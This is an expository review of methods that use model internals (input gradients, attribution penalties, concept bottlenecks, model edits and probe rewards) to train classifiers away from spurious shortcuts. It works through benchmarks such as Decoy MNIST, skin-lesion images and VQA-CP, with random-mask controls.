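# Using Model Internals and Gradients to Train and Repair Neural Networks

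## How a model's internals can be used to train or repair it

An image classifier is a neural network that learns from labelled photographs to assign labels such as "cow" or "car" to new ones. If nearly every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, the classifier can do well by detecting grass, and it may then miss a cow that stands somewhere else. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) describes a system that correctly labelled cows on alpine pastures but missed a cow in a beach scene, where it returned "no person", "water" and "beach", each with a confidence of at least 0.97. Grass here is a shortcut, also called a spurious feature, because it predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions where people will use the model.

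Researchers can often find such a fault by examining the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer and how that answer responds to small changes. Most work on these internals only diagnoses faults, but the same quantities can also help train a network that avoids the shortcut or repair one that has already learned it.

Ordinary testing does not catch a shortcut, because developers usually split one pool of data at random into a training set and a test set. If the cows in the training set stand on grass, so do the cows in the test set. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows the effect with a small network that learned to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement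 but no better than random guessing on images without it, because it had learned the positions. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all fit the training labels. Telling these rules apart requires a distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is tested or used on. For example, a model trained on cows on grass could be tested on cows on beaches.

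### Activations, gradients and directions

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes a vector of numbers from the layer before, combines them using adjustable numbers called weights, and passes on a new vector, called the layer's activation. A loss function measures the network's error on the training examples as a single number. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights measures how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Training moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

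One can also hold the weights fixed and take the derivative of the model's output with respect to each input feature, such as each pixel. These derivatives form the input gradient, which shows how a small change in each feature would change the output.

A toy cow detector with two inputs illustrates the difference. Let $g$ be 1 if the picture contains grass and 0 otherwise, let $s$ be 1 if it contains a cow-shaped outline and 0 otherwise, and let the score be $z = w_g g + w_s s + b$, which the sigmoid function converts into the probability $p$ of "cow". The input gradient of the score is $(w_g, w_s)$, which measures how much the score depends on grass and on shape. For a picture of a cow, the usual loss is $-\log p$, and its gradient with respect to the two weights is $-(1-p)(g, s)$. Suppose that every cow in the training set stands on grass and that no other picture has grass in it. Then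 $g$ and $s$ are equal in every picture, so training changes both weights by the same amount. If both weights start at zero, they stay equal, and a cow on a beach gets the same score as an empty meadow, however long the detector trains on these pictures.

Real images have many thousands of input values, so researchers summarise how the output depends on them in an attribution map, or saliency map. The map gives each part of the input a score meant to show how much that part influenced the output. The simplest kind shows the size of the input gradient at each pixel. Another kind, occlusion, hides one patch of the image at a time and records how much the output changes.

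Concepts are often a better unit than pixels because people think in concepts, which are properties they can name, such as "bone spur" or "red wing". A model may represent these internally. To find out whether it does, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the model's activations. They often look for a direction, a vector in activation space along which the concept varies. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of work on language models, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain why directions tend to work better than single neurons. Networks represent more features than they have neurons by placing the features along nearly perpendicular directions, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts.

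*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) points out that a successful probe is evidence that the activations contain information about the concept. To show that the model also uses this information, one has to alter the activations and find that the output changes systematically.

### From explaining a model to changing it

None of these measurements alters the model. In *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, Ross (2018) observes that explanation tools "cannot correct the problems they reveal", and he illustrates this limit with a medical case from Caruana and colleagues (2015). A rule-based system, trained on records of pneumonia patients, learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying. Asthmatic patients in the records did die less often, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A neural network was more accurate than the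 rules, but nobody could inspect it for the same mistake. The researchers therefore decided not to use it, and lost whatever else it had learned from the records.

For language models, Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguish localisation, which means finding the layer, weights or activations responsible for a behaviour, from steering, which means manipulating those components to change the output. They complain that earlier surveys often fail to separate the two clearly. Researchers have gone from diagnosing a behaviour to changing it in four main ways, which differ a good deal in what someone has to supply.

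One can penalise an explanation in the loss. An auxiliary objective is a term added to the main training loss to shape how the model solves the task. An explanation penalty is an auxiliary objective that punishes a model when its attribution map disagrees with what a person marked as relevant or irrelevant. The general form, which *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) sets out with a further term to keep the explanations readable, is

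$$\min \; L_{\text{pred}}(f(X), Y) + \lambda \, L_{\text{exp}}(\xi(f, X, Y), E),$$

where $f$ is the model, $X$ the inputs, $Y$ the labels, $\xi$ the attribution method, $E$ the person's marks and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty. In the toy detector, marking grass as irrelevant adds $\lambda w_g^2$ to the loss. This breaks the tie, since the detector can now lower its total loss by moving the work from $w_g$ to $w_s$. For images, the person supplies masks that show which pixels should or should not matter. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez published a penalty of this kind on input gradients in 2017.

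Another way is to supervise a layer with concept labels. Someone labels each training image with its concepts ("horns", "hooves") as well as its class, and the training loss makes one layer predict the concepts. In the concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, the final label depends only on those predictions. In principle, grass can then affect the label only if it is one of the concepts. A person can also perform a concept intervention, replacing a predicted concept value with another and recomputing the label.

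A model edit changes chosen weights in a trained model, without changing the training data, to alter one behaviour and leave the rest intact. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a classifier that associates cows with grass. Photographs of cows in varied environments are hard to collect, so the user instead supplies three things: an image, an altered copy of it, and a mask showing where the relevant concept lies. An optimisation then adjusts one layer so that it treats the altered concept as it treated the original.

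The remaining use is to score outputs with a probe. This suits tasks where checking an answer takes a lot of work, such as finding invented facts in a long text. A person or another model grades a sample of outputs, and a probe learns to predict the grades from activations. Reinforcement learning then uses the probe's scores as the reward, adjusting the model towards outputs that score higher. Prasad and colleagues used grades from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, which had access to web search.

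The person may therefore have to provide anything from one altered image to labels for a whole dataset. What they must already know matters as much. A mask helps only if the shortcut is in a different part of the image from the object. A model can also predict the label from a colour tint over the whole image, and outlining the cow can't separate the tint from the cow.

### Three questions to ask of every case

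In *Beyond Explaining*, Weber, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2022) reviewed ways of improving models with explanations. They concluded that the benefits can be significant, but success varies with the model, the dataset and the explanation method. Each case therefore needs its own evidence that behaviour improved under distribution shift, that the internals changed as intended, and that an uninformative signal would not have worked as well.

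The question about behaviour comes first because everything else is a means to it, and the choice of test data can reverse the answer. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) built a benchmark from pictures of clothing pasted onto unrelated photographs, with added shortcuts of known strength: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background that went with the label, or a colour cast. Strengthening the shortcut made an ordinary model more accurate on test images that kept it and less accurate on images that assigned it at random. A repaired model can therefore lose accuracy on images that keep the shortcut, as several in the study did. Whether that loss is a failure also depends on the model's accuracy when the shortcut is random.

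How to check whether a model's internals changed depends on the training method. After an explanation penalty, one would check whether attribution falls on the animal, and after concept supervision, whether a layer predicts the concepts correctly. But training has usually optimised the same quantity that the check measures. Dembinsky and colleagues penalised input gradients and then examined the resulting models with six attribution methods. Agreement with the masks improved most reliably for methods that also use gradients, and more weakly and less consistently for occlusion and two other methods that estimate importance without gradients. An improvement that appears mainly in the kind of measurement used in training is weak evidence that the model changed.

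Answering the third question requires a control condition, a version of the experiment that keeps everything except the factor under test. Ross gives a reason to include one. Marking every pixel as irrelevant adds no knowledge about cows or grass, yet the penalty still shrinks all the input gradients, which can improve generalisation by itself. A model may therefore beat ordinary training because of this smoothing. A better comparison would use random masks of the same size or, for the other methods, shuffled concept labels, an edit at an arbitrary layer, or a probe fitted to shuffled grades. Dembinsky and colleagues leave training on deliberately uninformative marks to future work, so their gains over an unguided model do not establish that the information in the marks caused the improvement.

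### Why a corrected explanation is not yet a corrected model

Ross states that if explanations faithfully describe how a model behaves, then constraining them should change the behaviour. Explanation penalties rely on this condition. It holds exactly in the toy detector, because the input gradient of the score is the pair of weights, but it can fail when the model is nonlinear. If the score is instead $\tanh(10g)$, which rises steeply from 0 and flattens near 1, the detector depends only on grass. Yet on a picture with $g = 1$ its input gradient is smaller than one ten-millionth, since a slightly less green meadow gives almost the same score. A penalty applied there has almost nothing to correct. Ross notes that input gradients can be small far from the decision boundary and can then fail to show what matters.

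Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved a more general result in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*. Under a common assumption about the structure of data, for any classifier there is another that gives the same outputs on all the data but whose explanation maps can be chosen almost arbitrarily.

That is possible in principle, but ordinary training might never lead to it. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested what happens in practice by training models to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. In the training set, 90 per cent of the images of sick patients were taken in one direction through the body, and in the test set the relation was reversed. Boxes on the images marked the regions that indicate the disease. The table gives averages over ten training runs. AUC is the chance that the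 model ranks a sick patient above a healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Overlap compares the input-gradient map with the boxes on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training method | AUC on the shifted test | Overlap with the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Ross's penalty on input gradients outside the box | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask, a related gradient penalty | 0.49 | 0.17 |
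| Training on images with the pixels outside the box shuffled | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff, which pulls the activations for shuffled and intact images together | 0.68 | 0.08 |

GradMask produced the best maps, but its classifier did no better than guessing. ActDiff produced the best classifier, although its maps agreed with the boxes slightly less than the untreated model's did. On a synthetic dataset from the same study, better maps did accompany better generalisation, so success on artificial images is a poor guide here. Viviano and colleagues caution that their samples were small and the shifts severe, and that a filter learned from material inside the box can also respond to things outside it.

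Dembinsky and colleagues found a similar pattern in their benchmark, which uses milder shortcuts. Methods that constrain the attribution map raised the share of attribution on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy under shift by at most 1.6 points. Even 1.6 is a generous estimate, because they chose the strength of each penalty by its accuracy on the shifted test. Training on views that showed only the object, cut out with the same masks, raised accuracy under shift by up to 4.8 points. The masks evidently contained useful information, but constraining the attribution map was a poor way to use it.

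Dembinsky and colleagues trained one model with all their objectives combined, on images in which a coloured square matched the label 95 per cent of the time. Accuracy under shift rose, the model relied more on the object, and the explanation maps shifted onto the object. But the maps became less accurate at showing which pixels affected the output. They interpret this as a sign that training changed the explanation more than it changed the model. An untreated model can score better on this measure because its map highlights the coloured square, which the model does use.

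## Penalising reliance on features marked as irrelevant

An explanation penalty helps only if lowering it changes what the model does, so it matters what the penalty measures. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) introduced the simplest version, which measures the input gradient at features a person marked as irrelevant. The method works very well on problems built to test it, but its results on medical images are much weaker. Later researchers have tried to improve on it by replacing the input gradient with other attribution methods.

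### The loss and its mask

Suppose there are $N$ training examples with $D$ input features each, and $K$ classes. The person supplies an annotation mask $A$, a table of zeros and ones with one entry for every feature of every example. An entry $A_{nd} = 1$ means that feature $d$ should not matter in example $n$. Ross and colleagues then minimise

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\, g_{nd}^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2 ,$$

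where $x_{nd}$ is the value of feature $d$ in example $n$, $y_{nk}$ is 1 if the example belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability the model gives that class, and the $\theta_i$ are the model's weights. The symbol $g_{nd}$ stands for the derivative $\partial\big(\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\big)/\partial x_{nd}$.

The left term is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which is low when the model gives the correct class a high probability. The right term, also standard, discourages large weights. The middle term is new. It takes the input gradient of the summed log probabilities and adds up the squares of the components that the person marked as irrelevant. $\lambda_1$ sets how heavily this term counts.

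An example whose mask is all zeros adds nothing to the penalty, so nobody has to annotate the whole dataset. The mask can differ from one image to the next, which helps when the shortcut appears in different places. The penalty is soft, so the model can still use a marked feature if that improves its fit to the labels enough to outweigh the penalty. Ross and colleagues preferred this to deleting the marked features because human masks may be imprecise.

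Ross and colleagues chose to penalise large gradients on irrelevant features rather than mark the relevant features and reward large gradients there. Rewarding large gradients would be a problem for examples far from the decision boundary (the inputs at which the model is undecided between classes), where a good model's output should hardly respond to small changes, even in relevant features. Nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be, either, whereas the gradient for an irrelevant feature should be zero. The drawback is that the loss doesn't specify which features the model should use instead, so if the data contain another shortcut that nobody marked, the model can start relying on that.

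### A model with two features

A logistic model with two inputs illustrates the penalty. It predicts the probability $p = \sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. At the input $(1, 1)$, a model with weights $(1, 3)$ and one with weights $(4, 0)$ both compute a score of 4 and so a probability of about 0.98. Both models therefore have the same prediction loss at this input, whatever its label.

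Now mark $x_2$ as irrelevant. The two classes have probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, and the gradient of $p$ with respect to the input is $p(1-p)w$. The quantity inside the penalty is therefore

$$\nabla_x\left[\log p + \log(1-p)\right] = (1-p)\,w - p\,w = (1-2p)\,w .$$

With $p \approx 0.982$, the factor $1-2p$ is about $-0.964$. Before multiplication by $\lambda_1$, the penalty is $(0.964 \times 3)^2 \approx 8.4$ for the model with weights $(1,3)$ and 0 for the model with weights $(4,0)$. Training can therefore lower the loss by shifting weight from $x_2$ to $x_1$, without changing the prediction at $(1,1)$.

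The penalty uses log probabilities because the gradient of the probability itself nearly vanishes once the model is confident. For the $(1,3)$ model, its squared second component is about 0.003, some 3,000 times smaller than the 8.4 obtained with log probabilities. Ross and colleagues report that the log version performed best in practice.

But the factor $1-2p$ is zero at $p = 0.5$, so the penalty vanishes on the decision boundary. At the input $(3, -1)$, the $(1,3)$ model computes a score of 0, so the penalty is also 0, even though the model gives $x_2$ three times the weight of $x_1$. The penalty can only detect this fault at other training examples. A model can even remove the penalty by predicting 0.5 for every input or, with $K$ classes, by giving each class the probability $1/K$. Only the cross-entropy prevents this. Ross and colleagues found that when they set $\lambda_1$ so high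 that the cross-entropy became negligible, the model did no better than random guessing.

Choosing $\lambda_1$ is also difficult because, if the held-out data contain the same shortcut, the model with the best held-out accuracy may still use it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the penalty and the cross-entropy are about the same size. In their test, being off by a factor of ten made little difference to accuracy.

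### A gradient of a gradient

This loss contains a derivative with respect to the input, and training must differentiate it again with respect to the weights, which requires a gradient of a gradient. In the two-feature model the penalty is $(1-2p)^2w_2^2$. Differentiating it with respect to $w_2$ also requires differentiating $p$, because $p$ depends on $w_2$. In a deep network, the software first works backwards from the output to obtain the input gradient, then works backwards through that whole calculation to find how each weight affected the result.

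Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun used this procedure in 1992 under the name double backpropagation. They penalised the size of the input gradient across all features and showed that this can improve generalisation. Ross and colleagues cite this work as the precursor to theirs and add the mask, which turns a general preference for smooth models into a penalty on a particular rule.

### Tests with a planted shortcut

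Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on three datasets where more than one rule fits the training labels, using a small network with two hidden layers for each.

The toy colour images measure 5 by 5 pixels and contain four possible colours. In one class, the four corner pixels share a colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all differ. In the other class, neither is true. An ordinary network learned the corner rule every time Ross and colleagues retrained it. When they marked the corners as irrelevant, it learned the top-row rule instead. Across a wide range of intermediate settings, it used a mixture of the two. Switching the network fully to the top-row rule required masks marking the corners as irrelevant on about 1,000 images, or 5 per cent of the dataset. Fifty masked images were enough when every training batch included some of them.

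Masks could also reduce the amount of data needed. When Ross and colleagues marked everything except the corners as irrelevant, the network reached 95 per cent accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without a mask. Marking the corners as irrelevant lowered accuracy when data were scarce. They suggest that the remaining rule, based on the top row, may be harder to learn, because four corners can match in 4 ways but three pixels can differ in 24.

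The Iris-Cancer dataset combines two unrelated tables. Each row holds four measurements of an iris flower and thirty of a breast tumour, and both sets predict the label. An ordinary network averaged 92 per cent accuracy on test rows, but 81 per cent without the flower measurements. After Ross and colleagues marked those measurements as irrelevant, the network's accuracy was almost exactly the same with or without them.

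Decoy MNIST became the usual benchmark for this kind of method. MNIST consists of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and the decoy version adds a 4-by-4-pixel grey square in a random corner. In the training set the square's brightness is $255 - 25y$ for the digit $y$, so every 0 comes with a white square and every 9 with a dark one. In the test set the brightness is random. The ordinary network got 99.6 per cent of the training images right but only 55 per cent of the test images. The same architecture reaches 96 per cent on ordinary MNIST, and marking the squares as irrelevant brought test accuracy back to that level.

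Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) reproduced this result in *Interpretations are Useful* with a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. The penalty raised test accuracy from 60.1 to 99.0 per cent. The researchers also point out that the task is fairly simple. The squares always sit in the corners, away from the digit, and a mask can cover them exactly.

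### Finding another explanation without a mask

In these experiments, the people who drew the masks had planted the shortcut themselves. For cases where nobody knows the shortcut, Ross and colleagues propose a procedure they call find-another-explanation.

The procedure starts from an ordinary model, trained with an empty mask. For each training example, it marks every feature whose gradient is at least some fraction of the largest gradient in that example. Ross and colleagues often set the fraction at 0.67, which usually marked 2 to 5 per cent of the features. They then train another model using these marks as the mask, add the features that this model depends on, and repeat. They stop when accuracy falls or the explanations no longer change. An expert can then inspect the models and choose the one whose explanations make sense.

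On the toy colour images, the procedure's first model used the corner rule, the second used the top-row rule, and the third did no better than guessing because both usable rules were now blocked. On Decoy MNIST, one round of marking restored accuracy to the level of ordinary MNIST, although some models in the last round began to use the decoy squares again. On posts from an atheist and a Christian newsgroup, to which no misleading features had been added, training accuracy mostly stayed high from round to round but test accuracy was unstable.

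The procedure depends on the first model using only some of the informative features. If it uses all of them, the mask soon covers everything. Later models then get a uniform penalty and, as Ross notes in the 2018 thesis, are no longer diverse. This would happen with the cow detector from the previous section, which gives grass and outline equal weight, so the first round would mark both. Ross also explores training the models simultaneously, which handles some of these cases.

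### Contextual decomposition and skin lesions

A harder test uses photographs of skin lesions that the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) publishes for research on cancer diagnosis. About half of the benign lesions have a coloured patch next to them, and none of the malignant ones do, so an ordinary network learns to treat the patch as a sign that the lesion is benign. Rieger and colleagues generated masks for the patches automatically, using a program that split each photograph into regions and marked those whose colour differed strongly from light skin.

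Another penalty, known as CDEP, replaces the input gradient with a method called contextual decomposition. The user chooses a group of input features, such as the pixels of a patch, and the method splits each layer's activation into a part $\beta$, which comes from the group, and a part $\gamma$, which comes from everything else. It carries both parts forward to the next layer. At the output they add up to the model's score, and $\beta$ counts as the group's contribution. The penalty is the absolute difference between this contribution (after conversion to probabilities) and a target, which is zero for a patch.

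Since $\beta$ is computed in a forward pass, training does not require a gradient of a gradient. Rieger and colleagues trained only the last layers of a network pretrained on a large collection of everyday photographs. The table gives the average AUC over three runs.

| Training method | AUC, test images without patches | AUC, all test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary training after removing the images with patches | 0.88 | 0.93 |
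| Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.94 |

CDEP did best, but only slightly. Throwing away the training images with patches, which requires no explanation method, achieved half of the improvement on images without patches. The gradient penalty had the only large effect in the table, and it made performance worse. Rieger and colleagues conclude that penalising gradients impedes the learning of relevant features. Their evidence is confounded, however, because the penalty used so much memory that they had to run it with small batches and a very low learning rate, and they could not search widely for better settings.

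The photographs also contained another shortcut besides the patches: doctors often place a ruler beside a lesion they believe to be cancerous. By a rough count, a ruler or other measure appeared in 13 per cent of the malignant images and 5 per cent of the benign ones. Both the ordinary network and the one trained with CDEP had learned to use this cue. Nobody had marked the rulers as irrelevant, so the CDEP penalty did not discourage reliance on them.

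CDEP is clearly new in how it handles groups of features. In ColorMNIST, another set of altered digits, each digit has its own colour in training, and the test set inverts the colours. No mask can separate colour from shape, because both occupy the same pixels. Rieger and colleagues instead penalised the contribution of individual pixels, since a pixel on its own carries colour but no shape. Test accuracy rose from 0.2 to 31.0 per cent, whereas the gradient penalty left it at 0.2 per cent. Guessing would give 10 per cent, so CDEP's penalty had a real effect, but the resulting network is still a poor digit classifier. Rieger and colleagues acknowledge that converting the images to grey would have solved the problem outright.

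The target importance can also be nonzero. Rieger and colleagues trained a network on records of criminal defendants to place more importance on race, so that it could learn how race relates to other features such as age. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the share that the network wrongly recommended for imprisonment fell from 47 to 39 per cent for Black defendants and from 22 to 20 per cent for white defendants. Hiding race from the network had reduced the share only to 44 per cent for Black defendants and barely changed it for white defendants.

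Rieger and colleagues also claim that CDEP is often orders of magnitude faster than gradient-based penalties, but it was slower in their own timings on Decoy MNIST. One pass through the training data took 4.7 seconds without a penalty, 11.2 with the gradient penalty and 17.1 with CDEP, which also needed the most memory. They expect CDEP to be faster when early layers stay fixed, as in the skin-lesion experiment, because training can then skip the gradients of those layers.

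### Expected gradients

An input gradient measures only the immediate surroundings of an example. It therefore misses the grass in the previous section's nonlinear detector, whose score $\tanh(10g)$ has flattened out by the time the grass value $g$ reaches 1. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, address this problem, known as saturation, with an attribution method they call expected gradients. For feature $i$ of an input $x$ it computes

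$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right],$$

where $f$ is the model, $x'$ is a randomly chosen training example and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The method picks a point on the straight line between the two examples, takes the gradient there and multiplies it by the difference between them. It then averages over many such draws.

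For the grass detector, a line from a picture with $g=0$ to one with $g=1$ crosses the steep part of the curve. The attribution to grass, averaged along that line, is $\tanh(10) - \tanh(0)$, or almost 1. If half of the training pictures contain grass, the overall average is 0.5, which is also how far the score for a grassy picture exceeds the average score. This is because the attributions always add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. A penalty on expected gradients would therefore be well above zero where a penalty on plain gradients is almost zero.

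Estimating expected gradients precisely takes many draws, but Erion and colleagues found that one draw per example at each training step is enough because the errors average out over training. They also dispute Rieger and colleagues' speed comparison, attributing the reported differences to errors in the reimplementation of expected gradients. They say that training with expected gradients is faster than training with CDEP in many cases.

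Erion and colleagues mainly penalised patterns in the attributions rather than marking features as irrelevant, which removes the need for masks. In one experiment, they used the activity of leukaemia patients' genes to predict how each patient's cancer cells would respond to drugs. They took a network of related genes from a biological database, and the penalty encouraged related genes to have similar attributions. Over ten retrainings, predictions for new patients improved significantly ($p = 0.002$). Applying the same penalty to plain gradients did not significantly improve predictions, so the choice of attribution method seems to have mattered here.

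Erion and colleagues also included a control that most work in this area lacks, a randomised gene network with the same number of connections. Using the random network did not change accuracy significantly ($p = 0.23$). This suggests that the biological information caused the gain, although they tested each network against training without a penalty and did not report a test of the real network against the random one.

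They also penalised differences in attribution between neighbouring pixels. This made an image classifier more robust to random noise, and at high noise levels it was more than twice as accurate as the ordinary model. On clean images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, accuracy fell from 93 to 85 per cent. They had chosen the penalty's strength from settings that lowered accuracy by up to 10 per cent. When they allowed a loss of only 1 per cent, the gain in robustness was modest.

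### How the methods compare

Each of these groups tested its own method with its own settings. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) compared six methods on the same data in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*. Three of them apply the squared penalty of Ross and colleagues to different attribution methods. The first uses input gradients, the second uses Grad-CAM, a coarse map computed at the last convolutional layer, and the third uses influence functions, which estimate how a change to a training example would alter the trained model. The fourth method is CDEP. The fifth, HINT, rewards attribution on the relevant pixels, an approach that Ross and colleagues rejected. The sixth, the counterexample method, leaves the loss unchanged and adds copies of the training images with random values in the marked pixels.

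The table shows test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. Decoy Fashion-MNIST has the same grey squares on pictures of clothing. The skin-lesion column uses only test images without patches. Training times are for Decoy MNIST.

| Training method | Decoy MNIST | Decoy Fashion-MNIST | Skin lesions | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.9 | 58.3 | 88.4 | 96 |
| Penalty on input gradients | 98.8 | 89.4 | 88.1 | 492 |
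| Penalty on Grad-CAM maps | 97.4 | 78.6 | 88.4 | 291 |
| Penalty on influence functions | 99.1 | 87.6 | 80.3 | 1,009 |
| CDEP | 97.1 | 76.7 | 87.9 | 451 |
| HINT | 96.6 | 58.2 | 87.7 | 286 |
| Counterexamples | 98.9 | 87.7 | 87.5 | 178 |

On the planted squares, the original penalty performs very well against its successors. It matched networks trained without squares, with accuracies of 98.8 per cent on the digits and 89.1 on the clothing. CDEP fell well short of that on the clothing, and its gain on the digits was nearly as large when Friedrich and colleagues marked arbitrary pixels instead of the squares. HINT failed completely on the clothing, though oddly it gained 21 points there when the marks covered only part of the relevant area. All these figures are somewhat optimistic because Friedrich and colleagues chose each penalty's strength by its accuracy on the test set, which a developer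 facing an unknown shift could not do.

They also tested whether the penalties could repair a trained network, by training one on the decoy images for 50 rounds before switching the correction on. The network recovered with every method except CDEP and the penalty on influence functions. With the input-gradient penalty, accuracy dropped sharply before it rose.

No method improved accuracy on the skin lesions. The gradient penalty did little harm this time, when it used the same batch size and learning rate as every other method, so the unfavourable settings in Rieger and colleagues' experiment may well have caused much of the drop they saw. Because benign lesions greatly outnumber malignant ones, accuracy could miss a small gain of the kind that Rieger and colleagues measured with AUC.

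The attribution maps nevertheless improved. Friedrich and colleagues measured how much of the patch area a map highlights. When they penalised Grad-CAM maps and also measured with Grad-CAM, this share fell from 35.2 to 0.9 per cent, while accuracy stayed at 88.4 per cent. They take the cleaner maps as proof that the method is useful, which is hard to accept because training had optimised those same maps. Their other results check the network's behaviour more directly. An ordinary network was 4.6 points more accurate on a test set whose benign images contained patches than on one without patches. This gap should have narrowed if the gradient penalty had stopped the network from using the patches, but it grew to 6.1 points.

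After Friedrich and colleagues penalised reliance on the patches, the maps also highlighted dark corners in some photographs, another possible shortcut they had not known about. They see this as a benefit, since a person can now mark the corners too. But someone has to keep checking, and each round of marking covers only what that person has noticed.

The counterexample method raises a more basic doubt about penalising explanations. It uses the same masks but never computes an attribution during training, and it came within two points of the gradient penalty on both decoy datasets in little more than a third of the training time. In 2026 Dembinsky and colleagues likewise got better results by using their masks to cut out the object than by using them to constrain the attribution map. However, the gradient penalty needs less annotation. A few dozen masks were enough for it on the decoy images,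 while counterexamples needed considerably more. When the masks covered only half of each square on Decoy MNIST, the gradient penalty still gained 19.6 points, while counterexamples gained 6.7 because the altered copies still contained part of the shortcut.

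## Testing whether correct explanations cause the gains

An extra loss can raise a model's accuracy even when the marks in it carry no information, so gains from explanation penalties should be compared with gains from the same penalties using random marks. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) made this comparison for two methods that had improved accuracy by 8 to 10 points, and found that random marks worked just as well as human ones.

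### A test that reverses the usual answers

In visual question answering (VQA), a model receives a photograph and a question about it, such as "Is this food sweet?". Models often learn to answer from the question alone. If 70 per cent of the training questions that begin "Is this" have the answer "no", a model can get 70 per cent of them right without using the photograph.

Agrawal and colleagues built the VQA-CP dataset in 2018 to expose this shortcut. They redistributed the questions of an existing dataset so that the common answers to each type of question differ between the training and test sets. In version 2, "no" is more common than "yes" in the training set but less common in the test set. A model that has learned the training frequencies therefore does badly on the test.

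Shrestha and colleagues started from a standard model called UpDn. An object detector picks out regions of the photograph and describes each one with a vector, and UpDn then weights these vectors according to the question. UpDn answered 84.0 per cent of the training questions correctly but only 40.1 per cent of the test questions.

### HINT and SCR

Both methods under test fine-tune UpDn so that its gradients agree with human cues about where to look. They measure the sensitivity of an answer $a$ to region $i$ as

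$$S(a, v_i) = \sum_j \frac{\partial P(a \mid \text{image}, \text{question})}{\partial v_{ij}},$$

where $v_i$ is the vector for the region and $j$ runs over its components. This is an input gradient, added up over one region.

*Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) introduced HINT, whose cues are attention maps recorded while people uncovered blurred parts of a photograph to answer a question. HINT compares regions in pairs and penalises the model when its sensitivities to them for the correct answer are in a different order from their human scores. Suppose people score a plate 0.9, the table 0.4 and a window 0.1, while the model's sensitivities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. The model ranks the plate below both the table and the window, so HINT penalises those two pairs. It doesn't penalise the pair of table and window, which is in the right order.

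Self-Critical Reasoning (SCR), which Wu and Mooney published in the same year, only divides the regions into influential and non-influential. It penalises the model if the correct answer is more sensitive to a non-influential region than to an influential one. It also penalises the model if a wrong answer is more sensitive than the correct answer to the region that most influences the correct answer. Shrestha and colleagues took the cues for SCR from people's written explanations of their answers.

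*Taking a HINT* includes example images in which the fine-tuned model "looks at more appropriate regions and answers better". Shrestha and colleagues object that such examples invite confirmation bias, because there are also cases where the model answers correctly while relying on the wrong regions.

### Replacing the human cues

Shrestha and colleagues kept both losses and changed only the cues. For irrelevant cues, they subtracted each human score from 1, which reverses the order, so the window in the example comes first and the plate last. For random cues, they drew each score uniformly between 0 and 1, either once for all of training or again in every pass through the data.

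The table gives accuracy in per cent on VQA-CP version 2, averaged over five runs. The random cues are the fixed ones. The last two columns split the test questions by type and leave out questions about numbers, on which every model scored below 15 per cent. The penalty in the last row uses no cues.

| Fine-tuning | Training | Test | Test, yes/no | Test, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 40.1 | 41.1 | 47.2 |
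| HINT, human cues | 73.9 | 48.2 | 65.2 | 47.5 |
| HINT, irrelevant cues | 71.2 | 48.0 | 67.2 | 47.1 |
| HINT, random cues | 72.0 | 48.1 | 66.9 | 46.9 |
| SCR, human cues | 75.9 | 49.1 | 70.3 | 48.0 |
| SCR, irrelevant cues | 75.7 | 49.2 | 73.4 | 46.4 |
| SCR, random cues | 70.0 | 49.1 | 74.7 | 45.1 |
| Penalty on all answers | 78.0 | 48.9 | 69.8 | 47.8 |

Redrawing the random cues in every pass made no difference either (48.1 per cent for HINT and 49.2 for SCR). Statistical tests found no significant difference between the versions of either method. This alone does not prove the versions equal, but their overall accuracies differed by at most 0.2 points, while they gained 8 or 9 points over the baseline. The versions also tended to get the same questions right. HINT with human cues agreed with its irrelevant and random versions on 90 to 92 per cent of the test questions, and with the baseline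 on 84 per cent.

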